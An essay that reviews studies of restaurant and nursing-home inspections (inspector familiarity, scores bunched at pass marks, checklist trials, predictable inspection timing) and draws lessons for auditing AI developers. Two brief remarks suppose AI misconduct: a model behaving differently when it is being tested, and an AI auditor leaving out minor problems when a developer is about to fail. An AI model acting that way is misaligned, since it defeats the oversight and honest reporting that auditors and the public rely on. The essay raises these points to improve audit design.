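Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, analysed 426,831 inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants by 358 inspectors. Inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time reported an average of 9.36 violations, 27% more than the 7.38 reported by returning inspectors.

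The number of recorded violations jumps whenever a new inspector takes over, falls sharply on that inspector's second visit, and then changes little until the next inspector arrives. If the decline came only from restaurants fixing their problems, the next inspector should also find few violations. The jump suggests that the previous inspector had stopped recording some violations.

Jin and Lee checked whether Florida sent new inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants, and found that a restaurant's previous violations hardly predicted whether it would get a new inspector. They also found the same pattern when they looked at changes of inspector that followed retirements or hiring in the area, which have little to do with any particular restaurant's hygiene.

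Jin and Lee propose two mechanisms. The first is that inspectors care about different things, and restaurants learn what their own inspector cares about. If an inspector is strict about bathrooms and relaxed about food temperatures, the owner will concentrate on the bathrooms, and a new inspector who is strict about temperatures will find many violations. The second is that inspectors pay less attention over time. A new inspector checks the whole restaurant, while a returning one mainly checks the places that had problems before.

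To separate differences in strictness from fading attention, Jin and Lee estimated how strict each inspector was in each category of violation and adjusted for the difference between successive inspectors. New inspectors still reported 17.5% more critical violations, 14.6% more risk factors (another category of violation) and 12.7% more non-critical violations than an inspector returning for a second visit. Jin and Lee attribute this remaining gap to attention, so fading attention would account for about half to two-thirds of the original 27%.

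This is inferred by ruling out other explanations, since nobody measured attention. Jin and Lee argue against corruption by noting that only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine and that a separate branch set the amount. That makes bribery unlikely, but it does not rule out sympathy. An inspector who has come to know the owner may see a violation and let it go, which would look the same in the records as overlooking it.

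Public restaurant grades in Los Angeles follow a similar pattern. In records of 336,208 inspections of 27,119 restaurants by 493 inspectors between 2000 and 2010, grades were higher when the same inspector had visited repeatedly, and they dropped when a new one arrived. The chance of a downgrade on the new inspector's arrival was 71% higher for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the previous inspector's number of visits.

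The 71% is a relative increase in the chance of a downgrade, not the share of restaurants that lost a grade. Assuming a natural logarithm, it applies when the number of visits is multiplied by about 2.7, for example from three to eight. Suppose two restaurants have both just received a new inspector, and one had seen its old inspector nearly three times as often as the other. If the restaurant with fewer visits had a 5% chance of a downgrade, the one with more visits would have a chance of about 8.6%.

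Two other findings from Los Angeles make it less likely that long relationships simply produced cleaner restaurants. Inspectors who had visited a restaurant more often marked more rules as "Not Observed", which lets an inspector avoid citing a violation without certifying that the restaurant complied. Consumers were also somewhat more likely to complain about restaurants whose inspectors had visited them more often.

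Familiarity may also have affected Ho's comparison of cities. A lenient inspector who returns to the same restaurant will give it consistently good scores, so if San Diego's inspectors tended to return, some of the consistency there may have come from the inspectors rather than the restaurants. Evidence from Florida suggests that returning inspectors don't fully explain San Diego's consistency. They made 73% of the inspections in Jin and Lee's Florida sample, yet Ho found the state's results almost as inconsistent as New York's.

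The obvious remedy is to rotate inspectors. Jin and Lee simulated assigning inspectors at random within each district, which would raise the share of inspections done by someone new to the restaurant from 27% to over 80%. Inspectors would report about 18% more critical violations and 11% more non-critical ones. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one would increase reported violations by 12 to 17 times as much as random assignment would, but the strictest inspector is not necessarily the most accurate.

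Rotation may be harder in AI auditing, because newcomers have to learn how a developer's models and internal systems work before they can find much. An easier version would be to keep the experienced team and add one or two people who have never audited the company.

### Scores that stop at the pass mark

In San Diego, where an A requires 90 points, 703 restaurants scored exactly 90 and two scored 89. Ho found similar jumps wherever there were grades. Before New York introduced grades, inspectors there gave a score of 13 slightly less often than 14. After 13 became the worst score that still earned an A, they gave it 2.8 times as often as 14. When Louisville lowered its cut-off for an A from 93 to 90, the jump moved with it. El Paso, Austin and Seattle, which scored restaurants without grading them, showed little sign of such jumps.

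Grades therefore very probably cause the bunching, but either restaurants or inspectors could be responding to them. Restaurants might clean just enough to get an A, although it's hard to aim for exactly 90 without knowing what the inspector will notice. Inspectors can reach 90 easily, because they choose which violations to cite and often how many points to deduct. One San Diego inspector said some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but added, "I usually warn somebody at that point."

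In Los Angeles County, where an A also requires a score of at least 90, most violations carry a fixed deduction, but for some the inspector chooses between 2 and 4 points according to severity. Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, examined inspections from 2014 to 2016 and found that inspectors chose the smaller deduction substantially more often when the choice could affect the grade.

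In 2017, the county tried to deal with the bunching by deducting an additional 3 points from any restaurant with more than one 4-point violation in the same inspection. *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (Makofske, 2025) used this change as a test. For example, two restaurants might each have lost 5 points when the inspector finds another violation that could be scored as 2 points or 4.

| Points lost so far | Final score if the inspector deducts 2 | If the inspector deducts 4, before the rule | If the inspector deducts 4, after the rule |
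|---|---|---|---|
| One 4-point and one 1-point violation | 93 (A) | 91 (A) | 88 (B) |
| Five 1-point violations | 93 (A) | 91 (A) | 91 (A) |

The inspector's choice affected neither restaurant's grade before 2017, and only the first restaurant's grade afterward. If inspectors judge severity honestly, the rule should not change how often they choose the smaller deduction for restaurants like the first, compared with restaurants like the second.

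Makofske estimates that the county's harsher consequences for serious violations caused a 46% relative increase in inspectors' use of the smaller deduction, which records a violation as less serious. If inspectors had previously chosen it half the time, for example, they would now choose it 73% of the time.

Some inspectors were highly sensitive to the grade, while others ignored it. Those who ignored it chose the smaller deduction fairly often, whether or not a grade was at stake. The inspectors most sensitive to the grade appeared to be stricter in general, and Makofske suggests that they may be the more reliable reporters of violations overall. A regulator that dismissed everyone with a suspicious number of 90s could therefore lose some of its best inspectors and keep those who are always lenient.

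The Los Angeles studies concern violations that inspectors recorded but may have described as less serious than they were. A rule change in Las Vegas made it possible to estimate how many violations inspectors there left out altogether. Until the end of 2012, a critical violation carried 5 points, a major one 3 and a minor one 1, and a restaurant could keep its A with up to 10 points. From January 2013, minor violations carried no points, but inspectors still had to record them.

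After the change, restaurants with more points for critical and major violations also had more minor violations, as one would expect. Before the change, this was true only up to 6 points. From 8 points, as restaurants approached the limit for an A, reported minor violations fell sharply. Makofske estimates that inspectors left out 38% to 39% of minor violations at restaurants with 8 to 10 points for critical and major violations, and 90% at those with exactly 10, where a single minor violation would have meant losing the A. A similar drop appeared near the cut-off for a B.

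Inspectors probably left out minor problems when a restaurant with many serious ones was about to lose a grade, since such restaurants are unlikely to have been free of minor problems only at those times. An AI auditor applying a pass mark would also be tempted to leave out minor problems when a developer was about to fail.

### Why grades can rise when kitchens are no cleaner

The share of New York restaurants with an A rose during the first year and a half of grading, and the city credited the grades with making restaurants safer. But Ho found that the share of A's among the grades inspectors gave each month stayed about the same, and that average scores, if anything, got slightly worse.

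The inspection schedule explains much of the rise in grades. Inspectors return sooner to restaurants with poor scores, so A's last longer than other grades and accumulate. Ho points out that A's would accumulate even if inspectors assigned scores at random.

Allowing a reinspection within each cycle has a similar effect. About 39% of restaurants earned an A on their first visit, and 38% of those that first scored in the B range earned one on reinspection. The city presented the second figure as evidence of improvement. But if every visit gave a restaurant a 40% chance of an A regardless of its condition, 64% would have an A after two visits (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), close to the 61% that Ho reports.

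Restaurants that did not get an A on the second visit could also post a "grade pending" card until a hearing, and most did. In the last month of Ho's data, almost none of the newly inspected restaurants displayed a B or a C. In San Diego, owners can pay $142 an hour for a new inspection. Of the 62 graded restaurants that had scored below 90, nearly a quarter had an A again within a day.

These second chances also use up inspectors' time. Before grading began, 8% to 15% of New York's inspections were follow-up visits to restaurants that had scored 28 or more, the worst category. Afterwards that share fell below 5%, while 58% of the new reinspections went to restaurants that had first scored in the B range. The city planned to hire 20 more inspectors, so the number of visits to the worst restaurants may have fallen less than the share did. Ho suggests that some inspectors may have given borderline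 restaurants an A to avoid wasting a second visit on them.

### The order of the inspector's day

*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) examined thousands of food-safety inspections and found that individual inspectors cited fewer violations as the day went on. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, citations fell by 3.2% with each successive inspection, so the fifth inspection of a day would produce about 12% fewer than the first. Inspections at risk of running past the end of the shift produced 5.1% fewer citations.

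Florida's records show almost the same result. Jin and Lee estimate that each inspection an inspector had already done that day reduced the number of recorded critical violations by 0.05, or about 3% of the average.

Advance warning is another possible reason, besides tiredness. Makofske analyzed buildings that house several food businesses and found that a business received 21% more penalty points when the inspector went there first than when the inspector got to it later in the visit. The later businesses had probably heard that an inspector was in the building. Such warnings are less likely to explain the pattern when an inspector's stops are scattered across a city.

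Inspectors were also stricter after visiting a site with poor compliance, by about 1.5% for each additional violation there, according to research by Ibanez and Toffel reported in The Counter. The effect was stronger when the previous site had become worse since its last inspection than when it had improved.

Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the effects of the daily schedule disappeared and the effect of the previous site doubled. Removing the schedule effects would make inspections more consistent, but doubling the effect of the previous site would make them less consistent, because a restaurant's score would depend even more on which site the inspector had visited just before.

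## Trials of checklists and of public grades

New York and San Diego differ in too many ways for their inspection records to isolate the effect of any one feature of a system. King County, which ran the peer review trial, provides two better tests. In 2005 it began requiring inspectors to give a verdict on some items but not on others, and in 2017 it introduced public restaurant ratings region by region in random order.

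### Does it help to tick every item?

The surgeon Atul Gawande popularised checklists in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009) as a cheap way to stop experts overlooking things. Legal scholars have since proposed them for prosecutors, judges and election officials. Ho, Sherman and Wyman used King County's records in *Do Checklists Make a Difference?* (2018) to provide what they describe as the first evidence from a legal setting.

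Before 2005, the county's inspectors had a form with about 50 items and wrote down the violations they noticed. The new form required them to mark every critical ("red") item as in or out of compliance, while for non-critical ("blue") items they still wrote down only violations. Inspectors had a list of criteria throughout, so the study tests whether they find more violations when they must judge each item.

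Citations of red items could have changed in 2005 for other reasons, such as cleaner kitchens. The blue items allow for this, because a general change in kitchens or enforcement should affect both kinds:

effect of the checklist = change in red citations − change in blue citations

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that red and blue citations would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they roughly did before 2005. The county had also rewritten much of its health code, so the researchers worked with its staff to identify 15 violations that had stayed the same in substance. They analysed 95,087 inspections from 2001 to 2009 by 37 inspectors who had used both forms.

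| Violations | Average citation rate before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five red items, now on the checklist | 1.2% | 1.1% | −0.1 |
| Nine blue items, still left to recall | 4.4% | 4.2% | −0.2 |
| One item moved from blue to red | 7.5% | 11.0% | +3.5 |

By this simple calculation, the checklist raised citations by 0.1 percentage points. The study's statistical model, which also accounts for differences between restaurants and inspectors, gives an effect of almost exactly zero, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.3% to 0.7% for a typical item. The relative change is more informative because inspectors rarely cited red items. The model's coefficient and standard error imply anything from a 14% fall to a 14% rise in the odds of a citation. The checklist also didn't detectably narrow the differences between inspectors.

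Inspectors had much room to improve. In King County they cited handwashing violations in 3% of inspections, whereas Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors observed them in 76% of their visits. A likely reason the checklist failed is that an inspector can mark an item "in" without checking it, as the Braithwaites saw American nursing home inspectors do.

However, the estimates behind this average varied by violation. The odds of a citation for touching food with bare hands fell by about 30%. For the three red items that inspectors cited least often, including contamination from raw meat, the estimated odds rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7. None of these increases was statistically significant, and estimates for such rare violations are very imprecise. So the study can't rule out that a checklist helps inspectors remember problems they seldom see, which is where a reminder would be most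 useful. This matters for AI audits because the most dangerous failures may also be the rarest.

Ho and colleagues add that King County's inspectors, whose median time in the job was 15 years in 2017, may have been too settled in their habits to respond. A checklist might also work better as part of a larger reform with training and teamwork.

### The effect of calling a violation critical

The one item that moved from blue to red concerns food worker cards, which prove that employees have had food safety training. The requirement didn't change, but inspectors cited it about 50% more often after the move. The researchers' model estimates the increase at 2.1%, which appears to mean percentage points.

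The county had labelled this item critical, moved it from near the end of the form to second place, and put it on the checklist, all at the same time. Since the checklist made no detectable difference to the other red items, Ho and colleagues attribute the increase to the item's new prominence. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single violation, and the checklist and the prominence could have worked together.

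It is also doubtful whether the extra citations made anyone safer. Evidence is mixed on whether training all food workers improves their hygiene. Of the 20 large metropolitan areas the researchers examined, only seven required such training, and only King County classed violations of the requirement in its most serious category. Checking cards may have left inspectors less time to watch how staff handled food.

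If AI auditors respond to labels in the same way, they will report more findings on items marked critical, whether or not those items deserve the attention. Designers should therefore base these labels on evidence about risk, but such evidence is scarce for AI.

### Why the medical evidence looks better

Ho and colleagues also searched for every quantitative study of whether a checklist improved an outcome outside the checklist itself. They found 79, of which 68 were in healthcare, ten in software and one in scuba diving. They found no published measurements of the effect in aviation, which advocates of checklists often cite as a success.

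The medical studies reported 98 main outcomes. Fifty improved significantly and four got worse, while the rest either showed no significant change or had too little information to classify. Among the outcomes from randomised trials, 11 of 21 improved and one got worse. Chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided result, though journals may be more willing to publish successes. None of the 12 software outcomes improved.

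Most of the medical studies compared hospitals before and after they adopted a checklist, or hospitals that used one with hospitals that did not. In the best-known study, complications after surgery fell from 11% to 7% in eight hospitals. But these hospitals had applied to take part, so their managers may already have been trying to improve safety. They also received training materials, site visits and data on their own failures, and some changed how they stocked their operating rooms.

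An AI auditor who plans to copy only the list needs to know which part of this package worked, though a hospital may not. Surgical checklists also make team members talk to each other before an operation, whereas King County's inspectors normally worked alone.

The researchers recommend a shorter form. When the county merged related items, such as two violations about garbage, the citation rate did not detectably change, so the separate items had added little. The researchers also tried a ten-item form in more than 400 inspections. They report that it worked well for speed and for agreement between inspectors, but give no figures.

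### A rating that allows for strict inspectors

By 2017, King County knew from the peer review trial that its inspectors disagreed, and residents had petitioned for ratings to be posted at restaurant doors. The county therefore designed a rating that would depend less on which inspector visited. It uses only critical violations, which inspectors cite more consistently, and averages the points from a restaurant's last four routine inspections. Ashwood and colleagues found that each additional past inspection improved the prediction of the next score, but the gain levelled off after four or five.

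Averaging four scores reduces the effect of a bad day in the kitchen or an inspector's lapse of attention, but it doesn't correct for leniency or strictness if the same inspector makes all four visits. The county assigned inspectors to ZIP codes for about three years at a time, so a restaurant in a strict inspector's area could get four harsh scores in a row. To correct for this, the county ranked restaurants against others in the same ZIP code.

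To see what each step contributes, suppose real differences between restaurants account for 4 units of the variance in scores, differences in inspectors' leniency for 2, and noise that changes with every visit for 12.

| Method | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One inspection | 4 / (4 + 2 + 12) = 0.22 |
| Average of four by the same inspector | 4 / (4 + 2 + 3) = 0.44 |
| Average of four, ranked within the inspector's area | 4 / (4 + 3) = 0.57 |

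The last line assumes that every area has the same mix of good and bad restaurants. If the restaurants in one area are dirtier, ranking within the area hides this. A reader of Public Health Insider's *Food safety rating on a curve* (2017) asked why people in one ZIP code should get worse restaurants for the same "Excellent" sign. The department replied that the ranking distinguishes restaurants with real problems from those that just had a tough inspector.

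Ashwood and colleagues found that when inspectors moved to new areas, their average scores stayed close to what they had been in the old ones. If the areas had caused the differences in scores, each inspector's average should have changed with the move. The researchers concluded that scores varied much more between inspectors than between areas.

To set the cut-offs, the county started from its 2015 results, in which about half of restaurants had no critical points over several inspections, 40% averaged up to 35, and 10% averaged more. In each ZIP code, it then set the limits for "Excellent", "Good" and "Okay" at the scores that best separated the top 50%, the next 40% and the bottom 10%. A restaurant averaging 5 points could be "Excellent" under a strict inspector and "Good" under a lenient one. The cut-offs were to apply for a year, so the number of "Excellent" ratings could rise or fall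 as new inspections came in. A fourth rating, "Needs to improve", went to restaurants that the county had closed in the past year or that had needed three or more return visits, regardless of their ranking.

The county gave no extra weight to repeat violations. From 2006 to 2012, restaurants with the same violation at two inspections in a row did no worse on average at the next one than other restaurants with the same two scores. In 2013 and 2014, they scored about 2 points worse. Around 2013, the county gave inspectors tablets that made a restaurant's history easier to look up. Ashwood and colleagues suspect that inspectors became harsher on restaurants they knew to be repeat offenders. Auditors of AI developers may be influenced in the same way if they read the previous audit before starting.

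### Did the ratings make restaurants safer?

Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020), in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, tested the ratings in what they describe as the first randomised trial of restaurant grading and health. Political pressure meant that the whole county had to have ratings in 2017, so the researchers divided it into four regions and randomised the order in which the regions received ratings, one each quarter. During the year, they could compare regions that already had ratings with regions still waiting.

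The researchers could not randomise individual restaurants because so few illnesses can be traced to one. Laboratory tests confirmed a King County restaurant as the source in only 21 of 3,280 complaints to the health department from 2011 to 2016. The researchers therefore used illness rates by region. They wrote an algorithm that grouped ZIP codes into regions with similar past rates, which gave the trial about an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in illness. They chose 20% because an earlier study had reported a fall of that size in hospitalisations after Los Angeles introduced grade cards.

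Illness data alone would not show whether inspectors had changed their behaviour. Somebody with no influence on the rating has to visit the restaurants to tell cleaner kitchens from more lenient inspectors. The county hired three outside contractors, whom the FDA helped to train. For 18 months they visited randomly chosen restaurants for about 20 minutes each and checked for a short list of risky practices. They gave no ratings and sent the owners no report, so they had no need to be lenient to avoid an awkward conversation. The county budgeted about $86,000 for their work.

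| Outcome | Estimated effect of ratings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported foodborne illnesses per 10,000 residents per quarter | +0.15 | −0.07 to +0.44 |
| Hospitalisations per 10,000 residents per quarter | +0.01 | −0.09 to +0.11 |
| Violations the contractors observed, in regions with ratings | +3% | −12% to +16% |
| Violations the contractors observed, in restaurants already rated | −5% | −19% to +7% |

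None of these effects is statistically significant. The confidence interval for reported illnesses includes a fall of at most about 7%, so the ratings very probably did not reduce illness by 20% in the short run. A smaller benefit remains possible. A slower one is also possible, because the last region received its ratings less than a year after the first, which left no unrated region for comparison.

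The null result is more credible because Elias managed the food programme under evaluation, and Ho and Elias report that champions of a grading system want studies to find positive effects. It is also more credible because the researchers fixed the regions and the method of analysis before the ratings began.

Confirmed outbreaks rose slightly where ratings had begun, mainly in the first region. The window signs carried a code linking to instructions for reporting food poisoning, so the rise may have come from more reporting rather than more illness. If a new rating scheme for AI developers encourages people to report incidents, the rated companies could similarly appear to become more dangerous.

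### Inflation or improvement?

County inspectors cited substantially fewer critical violations after the ratings began, but about as many non-critical violations, which don't affect the rating. The contractors saw no matching improvement in kitchens. Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that inspectors had become more reluctant to cite critical violations.

This is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on illness. The largest drop came at the start of 2017 in all regions at once, including those that would not receive ratings for months. The remaining drop was not statistically significant after adjusting for changes common to the whole county in each quarter, so the randomised order does not establish that ratings caused the drop. The researchers suggest instead that inspectors acted in anticipation of the ratings.

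The contractors' observations can't settle the matter, because they began in 2017 and nobody has comparable observations from 2016. Restaurants might also have prepared for the ratings by fixing critical problems and ignoring the rest, which would produce the same pattern in the county's records. But the contractors looked for the kinds of risky practices that count as critical, and they saw no further improvement as ratings reached each region. Many inspectors also changed areas in early 2017, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, because Florida's records show that inspectors new to a restaurant usually cite more violations.

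Anyone planning a similar check on AI audits should therefore send in the independent observers well before the first scores appear.

### The county drops its adjustment

Ranking restaurants within ZIP codes gave the county some protection against grade inflation. If every inspector becomes equally lenient, all the scores improve, but the restaurants stay in the same order and the next year's cut-offs become stricter to match.

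The county dropped this protection in 2023. *Behind the Kitchen Curtain* (2023), a Public Health - Seattle & King County newsletter for food businesses, explains that customers and restaurant operators found the ZIP code adjustment confusing and operators couldn't tell how to improve their ratings. According to King County's *Food safety rating system*, a restaurant that prepares food from scratch now needs an average of 3.75 points or less for "Excellent" and 16.25 or less for "Good" in any ZIP code. The county still averages the scores from four inspections for these restaurants.

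Public Health - Seattle & King County acknowledges in a flyer for Korean-speaking owners, *식품 안전 등급 체계가 6주년을 맞았습니다!* (2023), that inspectors' standards differ, and it promises more training and better use of data to check their work. Peer review had not removed those differences, so a restaurant's rating now depends more on its inspector than it did under the old system, although its owner can at least understand the rule.

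Designers of AI scorecards face the same choice between a rule that companies can follow and a score that corrects for the rater. AI auditors could rarely use King County's correction, though. Its inspectors aimed for 870 inspections a year, which gave each of them many restaurants to rank. If an auditor has rated only two developers, one high and one low, no one can tell from those two scores whether the auditor is biased.

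### Long audits by experts

Both King County studies cover visits of about an hour, usually by one inspector who has seen hundreds of similar kitchens. A team auditing an AI developer may spend weeks reading documents, interviewing staff and testing models. The team has more opportunities to forget something, so a checklist might help it more than it helped the restaurant inspectors. A checklist might also do harm if auditors fill in the form instead of following up something odd that no item covers. The studies provide no evidence on either possibility.

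Ho and colleagues propose randomising which items go on the checklist, so that an organisation doesn't need a second organisation for comparison. An audit firm with a 50-item list could require a written verdict on 25 randomly chosen items and leave the other 25 to the auditors' recall, with a new draw for each audit. Twenty audits would yield 1,000 item-level results, although results from the same audit would not be independent. The firm would also need a second team to look for problems the first had missed, since a longer list of findings could just contain more false alarms.

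## How inspected organisations prepare for the visit

A site can score better than it deserves because inspectors are lenient, but also because managers know roughly what inspectors want to see. Managers can work harder when a visit is likely, concentrate on the items that count towards the score, or supply misleading data. All three are forms of gaming, meaning they raise the score without lastingly improving safety, but they harm residents to different degrees and need different remedies. Most of the good evidence comes from nursing homes.

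### Working harder when a visit is near

US nursing homes aren't told when their next inspection will be, but they can guess fairly well. Gandhi and colleagues found that 74% of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. The chance of another inspection is close to zero for about 35 weeks after a visit, then climbs to around 10% a week for homes still waiting. The time since the last visit also helps predict the next one for mines, public housing, drug manufacturers and New York restaurants.

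To find out whether homes use this knowledge, the researchers needed a weekly measure of how hard each home was trying. They built an "effort index" from nine inputs. Six are hours of care per resident: total, registered nurse, administrator, full-time, overtime and weekend hours. The others are whether the home used contract workers, the share of residents not on antipsychotic drugs (which homes can misuse to keep people quiet), and the share not physically restrained. The index treats each input as a noisy sign of the same underlying effort:

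input = loading × effort + noise

A statistical method called factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations between the inputs. The loadings are 0.99 for total hours, 0.89 for weekend hours, 0.29 for avoiding antipsychotics, and close to zero for contract workers and restraints, so the index mostly measures staffing.

Nursing homes' effort starts fairly high after an inspection, while inspectors may still return to check corrections, and declines over about 20 weeks. It then stays flat until the risk of a new inspection rises, when it climbs by roughly 0.15 standard deviations, with one standard deviation being a home's ordinary variation in the middle of the cycle. Effort also rises briefly during the inspection itself. Homes in states with shorter inspection cycles increase their effort sooner, which suggests that they are responding to the inspection schedule.

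Over the inspection cycle, deaths fall as effort rises. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation more effort lowers residents' mortality over the next four weeks by 5.4%. Effort varies much less than that over the cycle, though, and a rise of 0.15 standard deviations implies a fall in mortality of about 0.8%. Staffing may not explain the whole effect, since managers may also become more careful in ways that the index doesn't measure.

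Homes could also produce this pattern by admitting healthier people before an inspection. The researchers therefore predicted each resident's survival from age, diagnoses and other facts recorded before admission, and found no detectable change in these predictions over the inspection cycle. In another test, they used only a patient's address and the time since inspectors had visited nearby homes, regardless of which home the patient chose. The link with survival remained in this test and when they followed patients for up to a year, so the extra effort did more than delay deaths by a few weeks. Nearly all of the effect was among short-stay patients, many of whom had just left hospital and were at higher risk of dying.

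### Do homes know the date?

Gandhi and colleagues think nursing homes respond to the general risk of an inspection and seldom know the exact date. Staffing rose on the day an inspection started but not on the days before it. Homes also did slightly worse when inspectors came early.

Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, are less sure. A contact at CMS told them the recorded start dates are unreliable. They also found that homes admit fewer people around an inspection (9% fewer on the peak day) and temporarily discharge more (4% more), mostly to hospitals. Both changes leave more staff per resident. The temporary discharges peak earlier than staffing does, which could mean some homes prepare before the inspectors arrive.

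The timing of inspections seems to make nursing homes look only moderately better than they otherwise would. Among inspections held 45 to 65 weeks after the previous one, a visit ten weeks earlier found only about 0.1 more deficiencies at the same home. That comparison leaves out the middle of the cycle, when effort is lowest and inspectors rarely come. In Gandhi and colleagues' model of the whole cycle, the effort homes have built up by a typical inspection reduces the chance of a citation by about 19% on average, so a home with five deficiencies might otherwise have had six.

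A larger problem for anyone using the score is that it goes out of date. The researchers estimate that 47% of the variation in quality comes from permanent differences between homes and the rest from conditions that change over time. Their estimate of how fast those conditions change implies that about half of the information an inspection provides about them is lost within six or seven weeks, and the published result may be a year old.

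### Would surprise inspections work better?

In the model, each home weighs the cost of effort this week against the benefit of doing well if inspectors come. Performance in an inspection depends mostly on recent effort. The current week has a weight of 75% and the week before it about 19%, so a home gains little from good care in the middle of the cycle. But large changes in staffing are expensive, so homes prepare gradually.

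Maggie Shi, one of the researchers, told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that predictability "turns inspections into a countdown". Effort rises with the risk of inspection, but each further increase in risk adds less, so predictable inspections produce less effort on average than the same number of unpredictable ones. Suppose a home makes no effort when the weekly risk is zero, 10 units when it is 2%, and 14 units when it is 4%. Average effort is 10 if the risk is 2% all year, but 7 if it is zero for half the year and 4% for the other half.

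The researchers used the model to compare several inspection schedules with no inspections. In the table, "information" is the share of variation in quality that the regulator can account for in an average week.

| Schedule | Lives saved per year | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Current schedule | 886 | 56.3% |
| Same number of inspections, fully unpredictable | 978 | 54.8% |
| Same number, on fixed dates | 771 | 56.3% |
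| 25% more inspections, current pattern | 1,112 | 58.9% |
| 25% more inspections, fully unpredictable | 1,225 | 56.8% |

Making inspections unpredictable would save 92 more lives a year, about as many as making them 10% more frequent, without the cost of extra visits. (The Gandhi and colleagues version of November 2025 put the current figure at 851 lives and the gain from unpredictability at 12%.)

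With unpredictable inspections, the regulator would lose some information because some homes would go longer without a visit. Gandhi and colleagues put the loss at 2.7%, and calculate that a regulator would have to value each percentage point of information at about 62 lives a year to prefer the current schedule. But they assume that the regulator already knows the permanent differences between homes, which account for 46.7 of the 56.3 points. Inspection timing affects only the other 9.6 points, and unpredictability would remove 1.5 of those, or about a sixth. Losing that information might still be justified if it saves 92 lives, but the loss matters more if the main purpose of the visit is to produce an accurate score.

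The legal maximum of 15 months between inspections is a more immediate obstacle to unpredictable timing. If every home had a 1 in 53 chance of an inspection each week, about 29% of gaps would exceed that limit. With an average gap of about 12 months and a limit of 15, a regulator can make only a few very early visits. It would need more inspectors or a longer legal limit to make the timing much less predictable.

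Laws that require annual audits of AI developers, such as the one in Illinois, could make the timing of audits similarly predictable. A developer also chooses when to release a model, so it knows when any assessment tied to the release will take place. It could move staff onto safety work for that period and back afterwards. The AI model itself may also behave differently when it is being tested. Surprise visits would be hard to arrange if auditors had to negotiate access each time, but auditors with standing access could choose when to look.

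### The good that a predictable inspection still does

The same research also provides the best argument for inspections. Residents receive better care in the weeks when a home hires more nurses because inspectors may come soon. By the model's estimate, the threat of inspection saves one life for every 17 or 18 inspections. With a team of five on site for 4.9 days per inspection, that is about 430 days of inspectors' work per life saved, or less than two working years for one person.

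The published 95% confidence interval for the total of 886 runs from 841 to 930, but it appears to leave out the uncertainty in the link between effort and survival. That link has a standard error of about 15% of its size, which by itself would widen the interval to roughly 600 to 1,150. The comparison between schedules is more certain, because any error in the link changes all the figures in the same proportion. The model also has to predict how homes would behave without inspections, which nobody has observed.

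However, the total counts only the effort homes make because they expect a visit. Inspectors may save more lives by making homes correct the problems they find. Chen and Dillender followed homes after 14 kinds of citation. Some kinds led to improvements that appeared within about three months and lasted, but those with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had little effect. There was little sign that a citation improved anything else in the home or at neighbouring homes. An AI audit could therefore reduce harm even if developers prepare for it. But its score would describe the developer at its most careful, and its findings might change little unless they were specific and had consequences.

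### Neglecting what is not scored

A less predictable schedule doesn't help if managers concentrate on the scored items all year. In 2002, under the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, CMS began publishing measures of some aspects of each nursing home's care, such as the share of residents who needed help with daily activities. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that homes then improved on the published aspects and got worse on the unpublished ones. There was no evidence that homes had cut staff or other inputs, so they seem to have moved effort from the unpublished aspects to the published ones.

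Lu explains in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* how the policy made such a test possible. Inspectors were already checking about 190 aspects of care, only some of which corresponded to the published measures. CMS also started the programme in six pilot states before extending it nationwide. A researcher can therefore use difference-in-differences, as in the study of King County's checklist, to compare the change in citations in pilot states with the change elsewhere, separately for published and unpublished aspects.

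Inspectors issue the citations, so homes could not produce the improvement just by sending CMS better numbers. But inspectors also knew which measures were public, and a shift in their attention could explain part of the result.

Nonprofit homes responded as strongly as for-profit ones. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on the unpublished aspects, although one might expect a charitable mission to protect work that outsiders can't see. Lu cautions that residents were not necessarily worse off overall. If the published aspects matter most to residents' health, moving effort towards them may be a good use of limited staff.

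*Does Information Matter?* also compared pilot and non-pilot states, using data from 1999 to 2005, but found that publication was generally unrelated to quality or to which homes people chose, although homes with more competitors improved more than others. Lu's study of nonprofits covers only inspections from January to September 2002, so the shift of effort it documents could have been an early reaction that later faded.

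The designers of an AI checklist could welcome this kind of response only if they knew which items matter most. If developers earn points for publishing a policy on cyberattacks but none for testing whether it works, a developer with few safety staff has a reason to have them write policies instead of running tests. Auditors could reduce this problem by adding a few unannounced items to each audit, drawn from a longer list of risks. They would have to leave those items out of year-to-year comparisons, since a developer's score could change just because the items changed.

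### Data that the home supplies itself

In 2016, nursing homes themselves reported the staffing and quality data used in their star ratings (Brookings, 2016). They had good reason to exaggerate, because after the ratings came out, one-star homes lost 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained more than 6%.

CMS now takes staffing data from payroll records, which Gandhi and colleagues describe as more reliable than self-reports. But the homes still report most of the quality measures themselves, as *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* explains. A home's own staff assess each resident and record, for example, whether the resident has had a serious fall. State inspectors check only a sample of these assessments.

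Hospital bills provide an independent record of nursing home residents' worst falls. For *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) searched Medicare hospital claims for falls that had caused a major injury. Investigators matched each claim to a nursing home resident who had left for hospital within a day of the admission, then checked whether the home had recorded the fall. Between July 2022 and June 2023, homes failed to report 18,369 of 42,236 such falls, or 43%. For-profit homes failed to report 45%, nonprofits 39% and government homes 33%. The unreported share ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC.

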